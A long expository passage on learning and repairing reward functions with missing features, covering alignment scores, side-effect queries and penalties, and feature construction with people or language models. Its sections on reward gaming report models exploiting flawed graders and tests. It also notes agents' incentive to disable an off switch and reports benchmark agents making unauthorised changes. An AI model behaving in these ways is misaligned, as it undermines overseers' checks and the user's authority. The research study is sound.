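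The three-route example shows how the score can reveal a missing feature. The person ranks the detour first, then the long way round, then the direct route. The length-only proxy orders one pair of routes as the person does and two pairs the opposite way, so its score is −0.33. Reversing the sign of the weight, so that the robot prefers long routes, raises the score to 0.33, and no other weight does better. If the best achievable score is well below 1, either the features are inadequate or the person's rankings are inconsistent.

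The options can also involve chance. In a driving example that uses the same three rewards as above, Muslimani and colleagues add a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes otherwise. Its expected reward is 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is 0.67.

To find out whether the score helps designers, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All of them could see a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's, though the researchers had generated it from the task's true measure of success. The participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. They also rated the work as less demanding with the score (1.96 on a seven-point scale, compared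 with 3.19 without it).

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% of the time otherwise. The difference is large, but the groups had only six and five people. The study also assumed that the eight features were sufficient, so it didn't test whether designers would recognise a low score as a sign that a feature was missing.

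A learned reward, such as a neural network, may have no readable list of features to check. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) shows a person what such a reward responds to by pairing a stretch of the agent's behaviour with an alternative that starts in the same state. For example, if driving straight earns an average reward of 4 and swerving earns 2, the person may guess that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

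Wehner and colleagues use search algorithms to look for alternative trajectories that are short, realistic and similar to the original, start at an important decision, differ from earlier examples and receive a clearly different reward. To test the method, they generated explanations of a learned reward for rescuing people from a burning building in a grid world. They then trained a neural network, as a stand-in for a human reader, to predict rewards from these explanations. Its predictions for new trajectories improved but remained imperfect.

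The algorithm's preference for pairs with different rewards makes it harder to find a missing feature. If a learned reward ignores the laptop, moving the coffee over the keyboard doesn't change the reward, so the algorithm would tend to skip the pair the designer needs to see. A designer could instead search for alternatives that look different but earn the same reward, then ask people whether they care about the difference.

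### Getting a warning before the agent games its reward

Gaming is limited as evidence because it reveals a missing feature only once the agent can exploit the omission. An arm too clumsy to flip a block would give its designers no sign that the reward was inadequate. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found make this problem worse, because a slightly larger agent may start gaming without any gradual decline beforehand.

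Designers can partly avoid the problem by training their strongest agent in simulation before using any agent on the real task, provided the simulator includes whatever the reward omits. Ranking checks don't need an agent, but someone has to think of comparing a flipped block with a stacked one.

Automatic monitoring can catch gaming during training, though only after it has begun. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran detectors for six kinds of gaming on 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. About 78% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught about 82% of the cases.

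Several studies from 2026 aim for earlier warnings, mostly using language models that learn to fool an automatic grader. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which loophole a model will exploit first. They multiply how often the model produces each trick before training by how often the grader accepts it. In a batch of 256 answers, a trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the grader 60% of the time earns about six rewards, so training reinforces the trick. In all 12 of the main runs that led to gaming, the trick with the highest product was the first to become common. The grader's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in 6 of the 12.

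The experiment also shows how long a flaw can stay hidden. The original model used one of the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to train it to use them more often. In two further runs, they blocked the trick that had won before. Gaming started only 10 or 20 steps later with a different trick, which suggests that blocking exploits one at a time is a poor substitute for adding the missing measurement to the grader.

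In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict when gaming will take over, meaning the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers are gamed. They fitted a simple simulation to ten training runs of a small model and used it to predict when this would happen in eight different set-ups with a larger model. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a prediction based on five real runs of the same set-up. They also used the simulation to choose the order of the training problems. With the chosen orders, gaming took over almost twice as late on average, which gives designers more time but doesn't fix the flaw.

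In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) look for signs of gaming in the model itself. While training a model on programming problems, they showed it solutions that passed flawed tests without solving the problem. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get through. The share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well rose above 35% about 40 training steps before sustained gaming began. Models that were gaming less than 5% of the time but did well on the questions reached a gaming rate of 37% within 20 steps.

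Beigi and colleagues also took a model that was already gaming its reward and switched it to an accurate one. Gaming fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the model still did almost as well on the questions. When they brought the flawed reward back, sustained gaming returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. So adding a missing feature late in training may stop the behaviour without removing the agent's ability to exploit the flawed reward.

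Each of these early warnings depends on exploits the researchers already knew. Lyu and colleagues started from a list of tricks, and Deng and colleagues needed a gaming detector and earlier runs in which gaming had occurred. Beigi and colleagues asked open-ended questions, so a model could in principle describe a loophole that nobody had listed. Their experiment did not test this, because it had only three loopholes, all known in advance.

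## Asking people about features the reward does not mention

An agent can sometimes help find a missing feature before anything goes wrong. If its plan would have a side effect, meaning a change to something its instructions don't mention, it can ask about that change first.

### Three readings of silence

Suppose a homeowner tells a robot to switch off the heater in the spare room, and the reward is minus the number of minutes the robot takes. A closed hall door keeps the cat in, but the reward does not include the door.

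| Route | Minutes | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the carpet and through the hall door | 2 | Dirty carpet, open door |
| Over the carpet only | 4 | Dirty carpet |
| Along the corridor | 5 | Moved box |
| Round the outside | 10 | None |
| Through the study | 12 | Disturbed papers |

The instruction doesn't mention the carpet, the door, the box or the papers. If silence means "do as you like", the robot should take the two-minute route. If it means "leave them alone", the robot should go round the outside. If nobody considered these things, the owner may still care about some of them, so the robot should ask before choosing a route.

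Under the first reading, the owner may lose a clean carpet or a cat. The second adds only eight minutes here, but some tasks require changes that nobody listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an omelette, which a robot can't make without breaking eggs.

### Finding the features worth asking about

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) adopts the third reading, but its robot acts on the second reading until someone answers. The method has five steps.

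1. Sort the features into three groups: free to change (such as the robot's own position), locked (never to be changed) and unknown.
2. Find the best plan that changes no locked or unknown feature. Here, that is the ten-minute route.
3. Work out which unknown features are relevant. A feature is relevant if, under some set of permissions, the best plan would change it.
4. Choose a limited number of relevant features, k, and ask about them all at once.
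5. Plan again, changing only free features and those the owner has just permitted.

With four unknown features, step 3 could require planning for 16 sets of permissions. The algorithm avoids most of this work by first planning as if everything were permitted. This gives the two-minute route, so the carpet and the door are relevant. Forbidding the carpet gives the five-minute route, which makes the box relevant too. Forbidding only the door gives the four-minute route, and forbidding both the carpet and the box gives the ten-minute route. No other combination can produce a new plan, so the robot solves four planning problems. The algorithm never has to consider the papers, because the route through the study is slower than the route that changes nothing.

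If every route changes something, the robot has no safe plan to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, aims to minimise the expected number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

### Choosing questions by minimax regret

Suppose the owner is willing to answer about two features. The regret of asking about one pair is how much better the robot would have done by asking about another pair. It depends on what the owner would permit, which the robot doesn't know, so the robot considers the worst case:

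maximum regret of Q = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

Q is the set of features the robot asks about, Q′ is any other set of the same size, and C is the set of features the owner would let it change. The value u(Q, C) is the reward of the best plan that changes only free features and features in both Q and C. The regret of asking about Q instead of Q′ is u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C). The minimax-regret question is the Q with the smallest maximum regret over all Q′ and C.

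| Ask about | Worst case | Minutes after this question | Minutes after the best question | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carpet and door | Owner permits only the box | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Carpet and box | Owner permits the carpet and door | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Door and box | Owner permits the carpet and door | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the box, even though the fastest route needs the carpet and the door. If it gets permission for either the carpet or the box, it saves at least five minutes.

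Maximin, the worst-case rule from inverse reward design, doesn't help the robot choose a question here. The owner might refuse everything, which would leave the robot with the ten-minute route whatever it asked. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) compared maximin with minimax regret for choosing policies while learning a reward through questions. The minimax-regret policies came much closer to the best achievable reward but took longer to compute.

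If the robot had a probability for each answer, it could minimise its average time instead. If the owner permits each change independently with probability p, asking about the carpet and door is better on average once p exceeds about 0.71. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also starts from the expected value of an answer, and notes that a question can be worth asking because its answer makes further questions useful. A method that asks only once, like the one in the example, can't benefit from these follow-up questions.

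Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a six-by-six grid where ten randomly placed carpets offered shortcuts to a switch. Over 1,500 layouts, they compared it with an exhaustive search, random questions and a greedy method that starts from the plan with the most to gain. In the heater example, the greedy method would ask about the carpet and the door. Their algorithm matched the exhaustive search and ran faster than it as k, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, grew. The greedy method did well when k was small, and every method did well when the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets. Their algorithm's advantage over the greedy method was largest when k was four and all ten carpets were relevant.

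No people took part in these tests. The method assumes that the owner answers correctly and that the robot knows exactly what each action does. Under these assumptions, a badly chosen question can waste the owner's time but can't make the robot less safe, because the robot changes only what it has permission to change.

### What people have already left alone

The robot might be able to answer some of its questions by looking around. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet looks untrodden, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should avoid it too.

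Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this idea into an algorithm. They assume that a person has been acting in the environment for some time, following a linear reward with occasional mistakes, and that the robot sees only the final state. The probability of that state under weights w is a sum over everything the person might have done:

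P(state | w) = sum of P(history | w) over all histories that end in that state

The algorithm looks for weights that make the observed state likely, while a prior keeps them from becoming extreme. It then adds the inferred reward to a multiple of the designer's reward, and the robot plans with the sum.

For example, suppose someone who doesn't care about a vase has a one-in-three chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, while someone who cares never breaks it. After five crossings, the probability that the vase is still intact is 0.13 if the person doesn't care and 1 if they do. An unbroken vase is therefore evidence that the person cares, since it is about 7.6 times as likely if they do.

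Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with two penalties on change. One penalised any difference from the starting features, and the other, relative reachability, penalised making states harder to reach.

| Test | Supplied reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
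| The same, with a moving toy train to avoid | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Collect apples, with a supplied reward of zero | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Replace the train's battery, as the reward requires | Works | Works if the penalty is small | Works if the penalty is small | Works |
| The same, but the reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Avoid a vase that was never near the person's route | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

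In the second test, the penalty on changed features made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, and inferred that the person wanted apples there.

The last test failed because the person would have left that vase intact whether or not they cared about it. When the algorithm no longer treated the person's starting position as known, it included routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

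These were small grid worlds with hand-written features, and the robot knew the effects of every action. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) learned the features and a model for simulating human actions backwards in time. Their algorithm used a single state to reproduce a skill in a simulated robot.

### When the present state reflects neglect

Suppose the homeowner has been ill for two weeks and the sink is full of dirty dishes. The algorithm would infer that the owner doesn't mind dirty dishes or even prefers them, because someone who wanted a clean sink and was able to wash up would probably have done so. A robot using that inference might leave the dishes, although the owner would be delighted to have them washed.

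A test by Shah and colleagues produced a similar error. When the algorithm assumed that the person had been in the orchard much longer than she had, the two apples in the basket looked like a poor harvest, so it underestimated how much she wanted apples. The same mistake did little harm to inferences about what to avoid, because the longer a vase survives, the stronger the evidence that someone is being careful. An intact object is therefore better evidence that a person cares about it than an unfinished chore is that she doesn't care about the chore.

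The state can also satisfy a preference that nobody acted on. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, as Shah and colleagues point out, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

Inferred preferences also tend to favour leaving things as they are, which can conflict with the task. Shah and colleagues suggest the robot could tell the person about such conflicts and ask what to do. In the heater example, a spotless carpet in a busy room would give the robot a reason to ask about the carpet first.

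### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also discourage side effects without learning which ones people mind. A general penalty gives the agent

task reward − λ × penalty

where λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline state.

Krakovna and colleagues calculate relative reachability as the average loss of access to other states:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

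In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Another version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room has two vases and ten places where the robot can stand, which makes 40 states. Breaking one vase puts 20 of them permanently out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both puts 30 out of reach, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler penalty based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline would be 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

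The baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one test, agents took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt may save it, collect the reward and put it back on the belt to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the effects of each action over time with those of doing nothing at that step.

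But doing nothing isn't always a sensible comparison. A driverless car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so the penalty would not discourage it from spilling coffee on the seats.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which protects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates the most reward it could still earn after an action and after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences and divides the sum by the total it could earn after doing nothing. Breaking a vase changes what the agent could earn under every auxiliary reward that depends on the vase.

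In tests where the agent could plan ahead with a perfect model, the method avoided all five of the side effects and perverse incentives examined. Five random rewards were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. The earlier version of relative reachability tested failed in two of the five cases, partly because it penalised only losses. Avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage it from disabling its off switch. But penalising gains as well can discourage the agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

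Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states and a simulator to calculate the baseline. A house described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation takes less computation because it needs just one learned value function per auxiliary reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single random auxiliary reward in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Their agents completed the task and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. But too much caution can stop an agent from finishing its task. In the 2019 experiments, agents never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

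Neither penalty measures what people care about. If the robot could wash the carpet afterwards, the simplest version of relative reachability would not penalise dirtying it, even if the owner objected. But it would penalise breaking eggs for an omelette the owner had ordered. The designer never finds out which changes matter, so the reward function is no more complete than before.

### How many questions people can answer well

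Questions do identify what matters, but people tire of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of a coding agent's requests to run commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers rejected. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

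Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session is a problem for any method that relies on correct answers. People reject 39% of the plans the same agent presents for approval, so they may give more thought to a few larger decisions than to a stream of small ones.

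More questions also don't reliably lead to better results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents handled airline and retail requests. Their average success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit on questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose further. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, favouring relevant questions that users could probably answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. A simulated user answered the questions, so we can only infer that asking fewer would try real users' patience less.

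### Whether language-model agents ask

Recent benchmarks use ordinary office and programming tasks to test how language-model agents handle actions that their instructions don't mention. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models from early 2026 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage was not authorised to comment on the linked internal ticket. The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask.

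Models that did the tasks equally well could differ widely in side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The benchmark counts every unauthorised change equally, so these figures measure how often agents exceeded their permission, not how much harm they did.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents also made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases and created unrequested files in up to 10%. Some agents rarely ask questions, even when a task is underspecified. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models such tasks and a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

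Newer models are much better at stopping when they can see a reason to. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. On average, 36 earlier models went ahead in 54% of runs when the search showed one reservation but reported a total of two, and in 20% when it listed both. Three of the newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either.

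But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, the newest models acted without asking in at least 93% of runs. A note that other reservations might exist cut this to under 15%, but it also stopped the models about as often when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up differs between the two situations, it must act without asking equally often in both, so no agent can do better by being more careful.

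A household robot with no feature for the carpet's cleanliness has the same limitation. On the four-minute route, only its own position would appear to change, so it would classify the route as safe and not ask about the carpet. Relative reachability would not penalize the damage either, because the clean and dirty carpets would count as the same state.

Zhao and colleagues got better results by changing what the agent could look up. In a simulated shop, they added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. They then changed the search to require a street name and return an account only if the street matched. When users were truthful and knew their street, agents completed almost as many tasks as they had when only one customer had that name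 and postcode.

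## Working out what the missing feature is

A robot that runs the misfit test can learn that length doesn't explain the detours, but not what does. The person might be avoiding the laptop, a wet patch beside it or a part of the table that wobbles. If the person makes the same choices in each case, β is equally low.

The robot can look for the missing feature in the demonstrations themselves, have a person teach it, or ask a language model to guess.

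### Building a feature from the demonstrations

Sometimes the robot already measures everything it needs but combines the measurements wrongly. Suppose a person is happy for the robot to carry an empty cup along the direct route over the laptop but wants it to take the detour with a full cup, and the robot can sense both closeness and fullness. Fullness is the same on all three routes, so a weight on it can't change their ranking. The person's choices require a weight on closeness below 0.43 for the empty cup and above 0.43 for the full one. No single weight can meet both requirements, so the robot needs a new feature, closeness when the cup is full.

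*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents an algorithm that searches for combinations like this. A designer supplies a large collection of simple components, such as "the cup is full" and "the cup is near the laptop". The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

1. **Optimise.** Give every state its own reward, chosen so that the demonstrated actions are the best ones. Keep these rewards as close as possible to what the current features can express.
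2. **Fit.** Build a regression tree that predicts those rewards from the components. Each branching point asks a question about one component, and states with the same answers end up in the same leaf. Each leaf becomes a new feature, with a value of 1 for the states in it and 0 for all others.

In the cup example, the first tree might separate states near the laptop from the rest. The next tree splits the leaf for states near the laptop by fullness, because the demonstrations still require different rewards for full and empty cups there. It doesn't need to split the other leaf this way, because fullness makes no difference far from the laptop.

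Levine and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway. One expert drove fast except in the right-hand lane, and another drove fast except near police cars. For the first expert, the learned reward led to the wrong action 22.9% of the time, compared with 27.0% for a standard linear method. The two methods differed more in speed. The expert averaged 2.41, the new method's car 2.31, and the linear method's car 1.07.

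Levine and colleagues also tried a boosting method, which trains classifiers to tell the expert's path from the best path under the current reward and uses the classifiers as new features. It did no better than the linear method, because it couldn't separate the relevant components from the many irrelevant ones. When they started it with only a relevant speed feature, it matched the expert's average speed exactly, but the car sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. They suggest that comparing only two paths gives the classifiers too little information, whereas the optimisation step in their own method considers every state.

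A tree puts each state in exactly one leaf, which can produce more features than the reward needs. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) lets several combined features apply to the same state and starts from a prior that limits how many there are. In a grid world where the reward depended on the distances to objects of two colours, this method found four features and the tree method found 21. Two of the four matched the conditions in the true reward exactly, and the other two also involved a third colour that didn't affect the reward.

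Both methods need a designer to supply the components. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) generates candidates automatically by multiplying state variables together, then selects those that correlate with the trajectories' probability. If the variables include the positions of the cup and the laptop, these products can express the squared distance between them. But if the robot doesn't record the laptop's position, no formula will recover the distance.

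Bobu and colleagues point out that the 2010 method also doesn't suit continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, and that it works only if logical combinations of the components can express the reward.

### Having a person teach the feature

A person who has just pushed the robot's arm away from a laptop probably knows why. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues ask the person to teach the missing feature directly, using an input called a feature trace. The process starts when β falls below the robot's threshold and continues as follows.

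1. **Collect traces.** The person places the arm where the feature is strongest, for example with the cup directly above the laptop, and moves it until the feature has faded away. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions.
2. **Turn the traces into comparisons.** Every position in a trace should have more of the feature than any later position. The starting points of different traces should have about the same value, close to 1, and the end points should all be close to 0.
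3. **Learn the feature.** The robot trains a neural network, φ, to agree with these comparisons.
4. **Refit the reward.** The robot adds φ to its features and uses the original push to adjust the weights. Then it plans a new path.

For the comparisons in step 3, the method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to a feature instead of a reward:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

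The person never has to rate closeness numerically, which people do unreliably. The traces still contain a lot of information. They averaged 39 positions in the main experiments, and a trace of that length gives 741 ordered pairs, so ten give 7,410. The formula allows for some mistakes, such as briefly moving the cup back towards the laptop.

When a trace can't start at the feature's maximum or end at zero, the person can rate its start and end from 0 to 10. The researchers needed such ratings for a feature that penalised hitting either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. The robot learned the general shape of this feature but not its details.

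### Teaching a feature compared with learning the whole reward

An alternative is to ask for full demonstrations and train a network to learn the entire reward from them. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a real robot arm. In each of three tasks, the arm had one relevant and one irrelevant feature but lacked a second relevant one, which was its distance from a laptop, the table or a person, depending on the task. The network that learned the whole reward also received the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 positions, longer than the traces.

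The researchers measured the error of each learned reward on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data. The rewards built from a taught feature were more accurate at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Their error fell as the number of traces grew, while the network that learned the whole reward showed no such trend. When the robot planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points, the taught features also led to significantly better paths under the true reward. Bobu and colleagues say the whole-reward network might catch up with even more demonstrations.

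Training on the arm's positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because the two were correlated in the traces, so the researchers chose just one of them for each feature. That choice requires a rough idea of what kind of feature is missing.

In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the COVID pandemic kept them from handling the real robot. Their features were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to those of untrained networks. The researchers then built rewards from these features, using an expert's pushes to set the weights. These rewards were still significantly more accurate than whole rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

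But the researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can work out for themselves which features the robot is missing. Some features are also hard to show by moving the robot's arm. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which may be too abstract for people to know how to teach.

The benefit of teaching every feature this way is less clear. In the extended version by Bobu and colleagues, the robot starts with no features, and a person teaches them one by one before giving demonstrations. This usually beat learning the whole reward, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

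In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) argue for learning the whole reward so that people don't have to engineer features for each new task. Their robot trains several neural networks to score a person's motion higher than slightly altered versions of it, and it can learn from demonstrations, pushes and rankings in any order. In their experiments, it learned tasks more accurately than existing methods, particularly when the task was new or unexpected.

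This works even if the person doesn't know which feature is missing. But the robot then has no separate laptop feature that a designer can inspect or reuse in another task.

### Asking a language model to explain the difference

Language models have learned a lot from text about what people care about, including that coffee damages laptops. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge to name missing features. Its method, ALGAE, repeats five steps.

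1. Find the best trajectory under the current reward.
2. Show it to a language model as the incorrect trajectory, next to the person's demonstration as the correct one. Include a description of the task, the positions of objects and the list of known features. Ask for one new feature that explains the difference.
3. Ask the model to write code that calculates this feature from the robot's raw data.
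4. Add the feature and use inverse reinforcement learning to refit the weights to the demonstrations.
5. Compare the new best trajectory with the demonstration. Stop if they are close enough, or go back to step 1.

With the length-only reward, the coffee robot would show the model the direct route and the detour. The two routes differ in many ways, including their curvature, but a model with the background knowledge that coffee can damage a keyboard will probably pick distance to the laptop as the missing feature. The boosting method also compares two paths, but it lacks this kind of knowledge to help it choose among the differences.

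Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. They compared it with learning a reward from the raw state and with two methods in which the language model was given no demonstrations. In one, the model listed features from the task description and inverse reinforcement learning set their weights. In the other, the model also set the weights. Scores run from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best.

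| Missing feature | Change at test time | ALGAE | Raw state | Model lists features | Model also sets weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to laptop | New destination | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Distance to laptop | Laptop moved | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Angle of cup | New destination | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Distance to person | New destination | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
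| Distance to person | Person moved | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

ALGAE did far better than the alternatives on the laptop feature, but on the distance to a person it did no better than having the model write the whole reward. Each figure averages only three runs, so small differences mean little.

Peng and colleagues found that the two listing methods tended to include many irrelevant features, which can make a reward less reliable. The problem was worse on a real four-legged robot with an arm, which worked among objects such as an apple, a towel and a textbook. When the model wrote the whole reward, it included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene. ALGAE's advantage was larger on the real robot than in simulation.

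### Knowing when to stop

In step 5, Peng and colleagues compared the two trajectories using the features in the true reward. A real user could not list those features, since the method is meant to find them. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest asking a person whether the robot's behaviour is right.

The robot can't easily replace the test with a comparison of its own. If it compares only the features it knows, it will overlook any that are missing, but if it compares raw positions, even harmless differences will make it continue. The prompt makes this worse because it is always a request for another feature, so the model will probably supply one even when the difference comes from an unsteady hand.

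One option is to hold back some demonstrations and keep a new feature only if it makes them more probable. Using the same demonstrations for fitting and testing wouldn't work, because an extra feature can never make the best achievable fit worse. The held-back demonstrations also need to come from varied layouts. If the laptop always sits on the wobbly part of the table, a feature for the laptop and a feature for the wobbly part will both pass the test.

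The other weakness is that the model proposes what its training makes plausible. Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only when the model's predictions agree with what the person wants. If someone is avoiding the wobbly part of the table and there is a laptop on it, the model will probably name the laptop. A stronger model might propose more explanations, but it would still have no information about the wobble unless someone mentioned it or the robot measured it.

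The prompts also narrowed the choice. For the simulated arm, they described the cup as fragile and likely to slip, gave positions for only the laptop and the person, and asked for an answer based on visible objects. So the high laptop scores don't show how well the method would find a feature that nobody had thought to put in the description.

### Later methods that use language models

*GRACE* (2025) needs only demonstrations, not the true features. A language model writes whole reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them using examples of both good and bad behaviour. On several tasks, agents trained on the resulting rewards did as well as agents trained on the true reward, while a standard imitation method failed completely. The code is readable, so a designer can check which features it uses. But code that fits the examples can still be wrong in situations they don't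 cover.

*Masked IRL* (2025) adds a spoken or written instruction to each demonstration and uses a language model to work out which information the reward should ignore. Giving the reward network the instruction as an extra input wasn't enough, because the network could still rely on accidental patterns in the demonstrations.

Another way to remove the stopping test is to let the person decide when to stop. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The system, FLEX, then makes up to three kinds of edit.

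- **Add.** A language model judges whether the existing features already cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code for it.
- **Generalise.** The model infers a broader aim, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and rewrites the laptop feature to include phones.
- **Mask.** The model checks each feature and removes those that look irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

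The words determine only which features the reward contains, and the robot still learns the weights from demonstrations. The person stops when they have nothing left to correct.

The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE in seven small navigation problems, each needing a different combination of edits. Both scored 1.00 when the only task was to add a feature. When the robot had to generalise an existing feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and ALGAE 0.59. When it needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. The problems were designed around FLEX's three edits, so they favour it, but they show how a method that can only add features falls behind when other edits are needed.

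In simulated tasks with five successive corrections and new objects after each, FLEX usually learned the true reward after one or two corrections. The comparison methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they kept adding irrelevant features.

Twelve people then tried FLEX, ALGAE and a method that starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. In a separate test, FLEX learned from the participants' typed corrections combined with an expert's demonstrations on a real robot arm, and it had learned the intended reward by the end of each series.

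The study still depended partly on the true reward. Each participant received a preset preference and saw the robot's trajectory next to a goal trajectory calculated from the true reward. Comparing two motions on a screen is easier than noticing, without a reference, that the robot is about to do something unwelcome.

Like ALGAE, FLEX relies on common preferences, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that it fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. A typed correction can give a reason that a pair of trajectories doesn't show, such as a wobbly table. But the model still determines how far to generalise the correction and which features to discard. If it extends a rule about one laptop to all electronics, the robot may take long detours around an old calculator that nobody minds getting wet.

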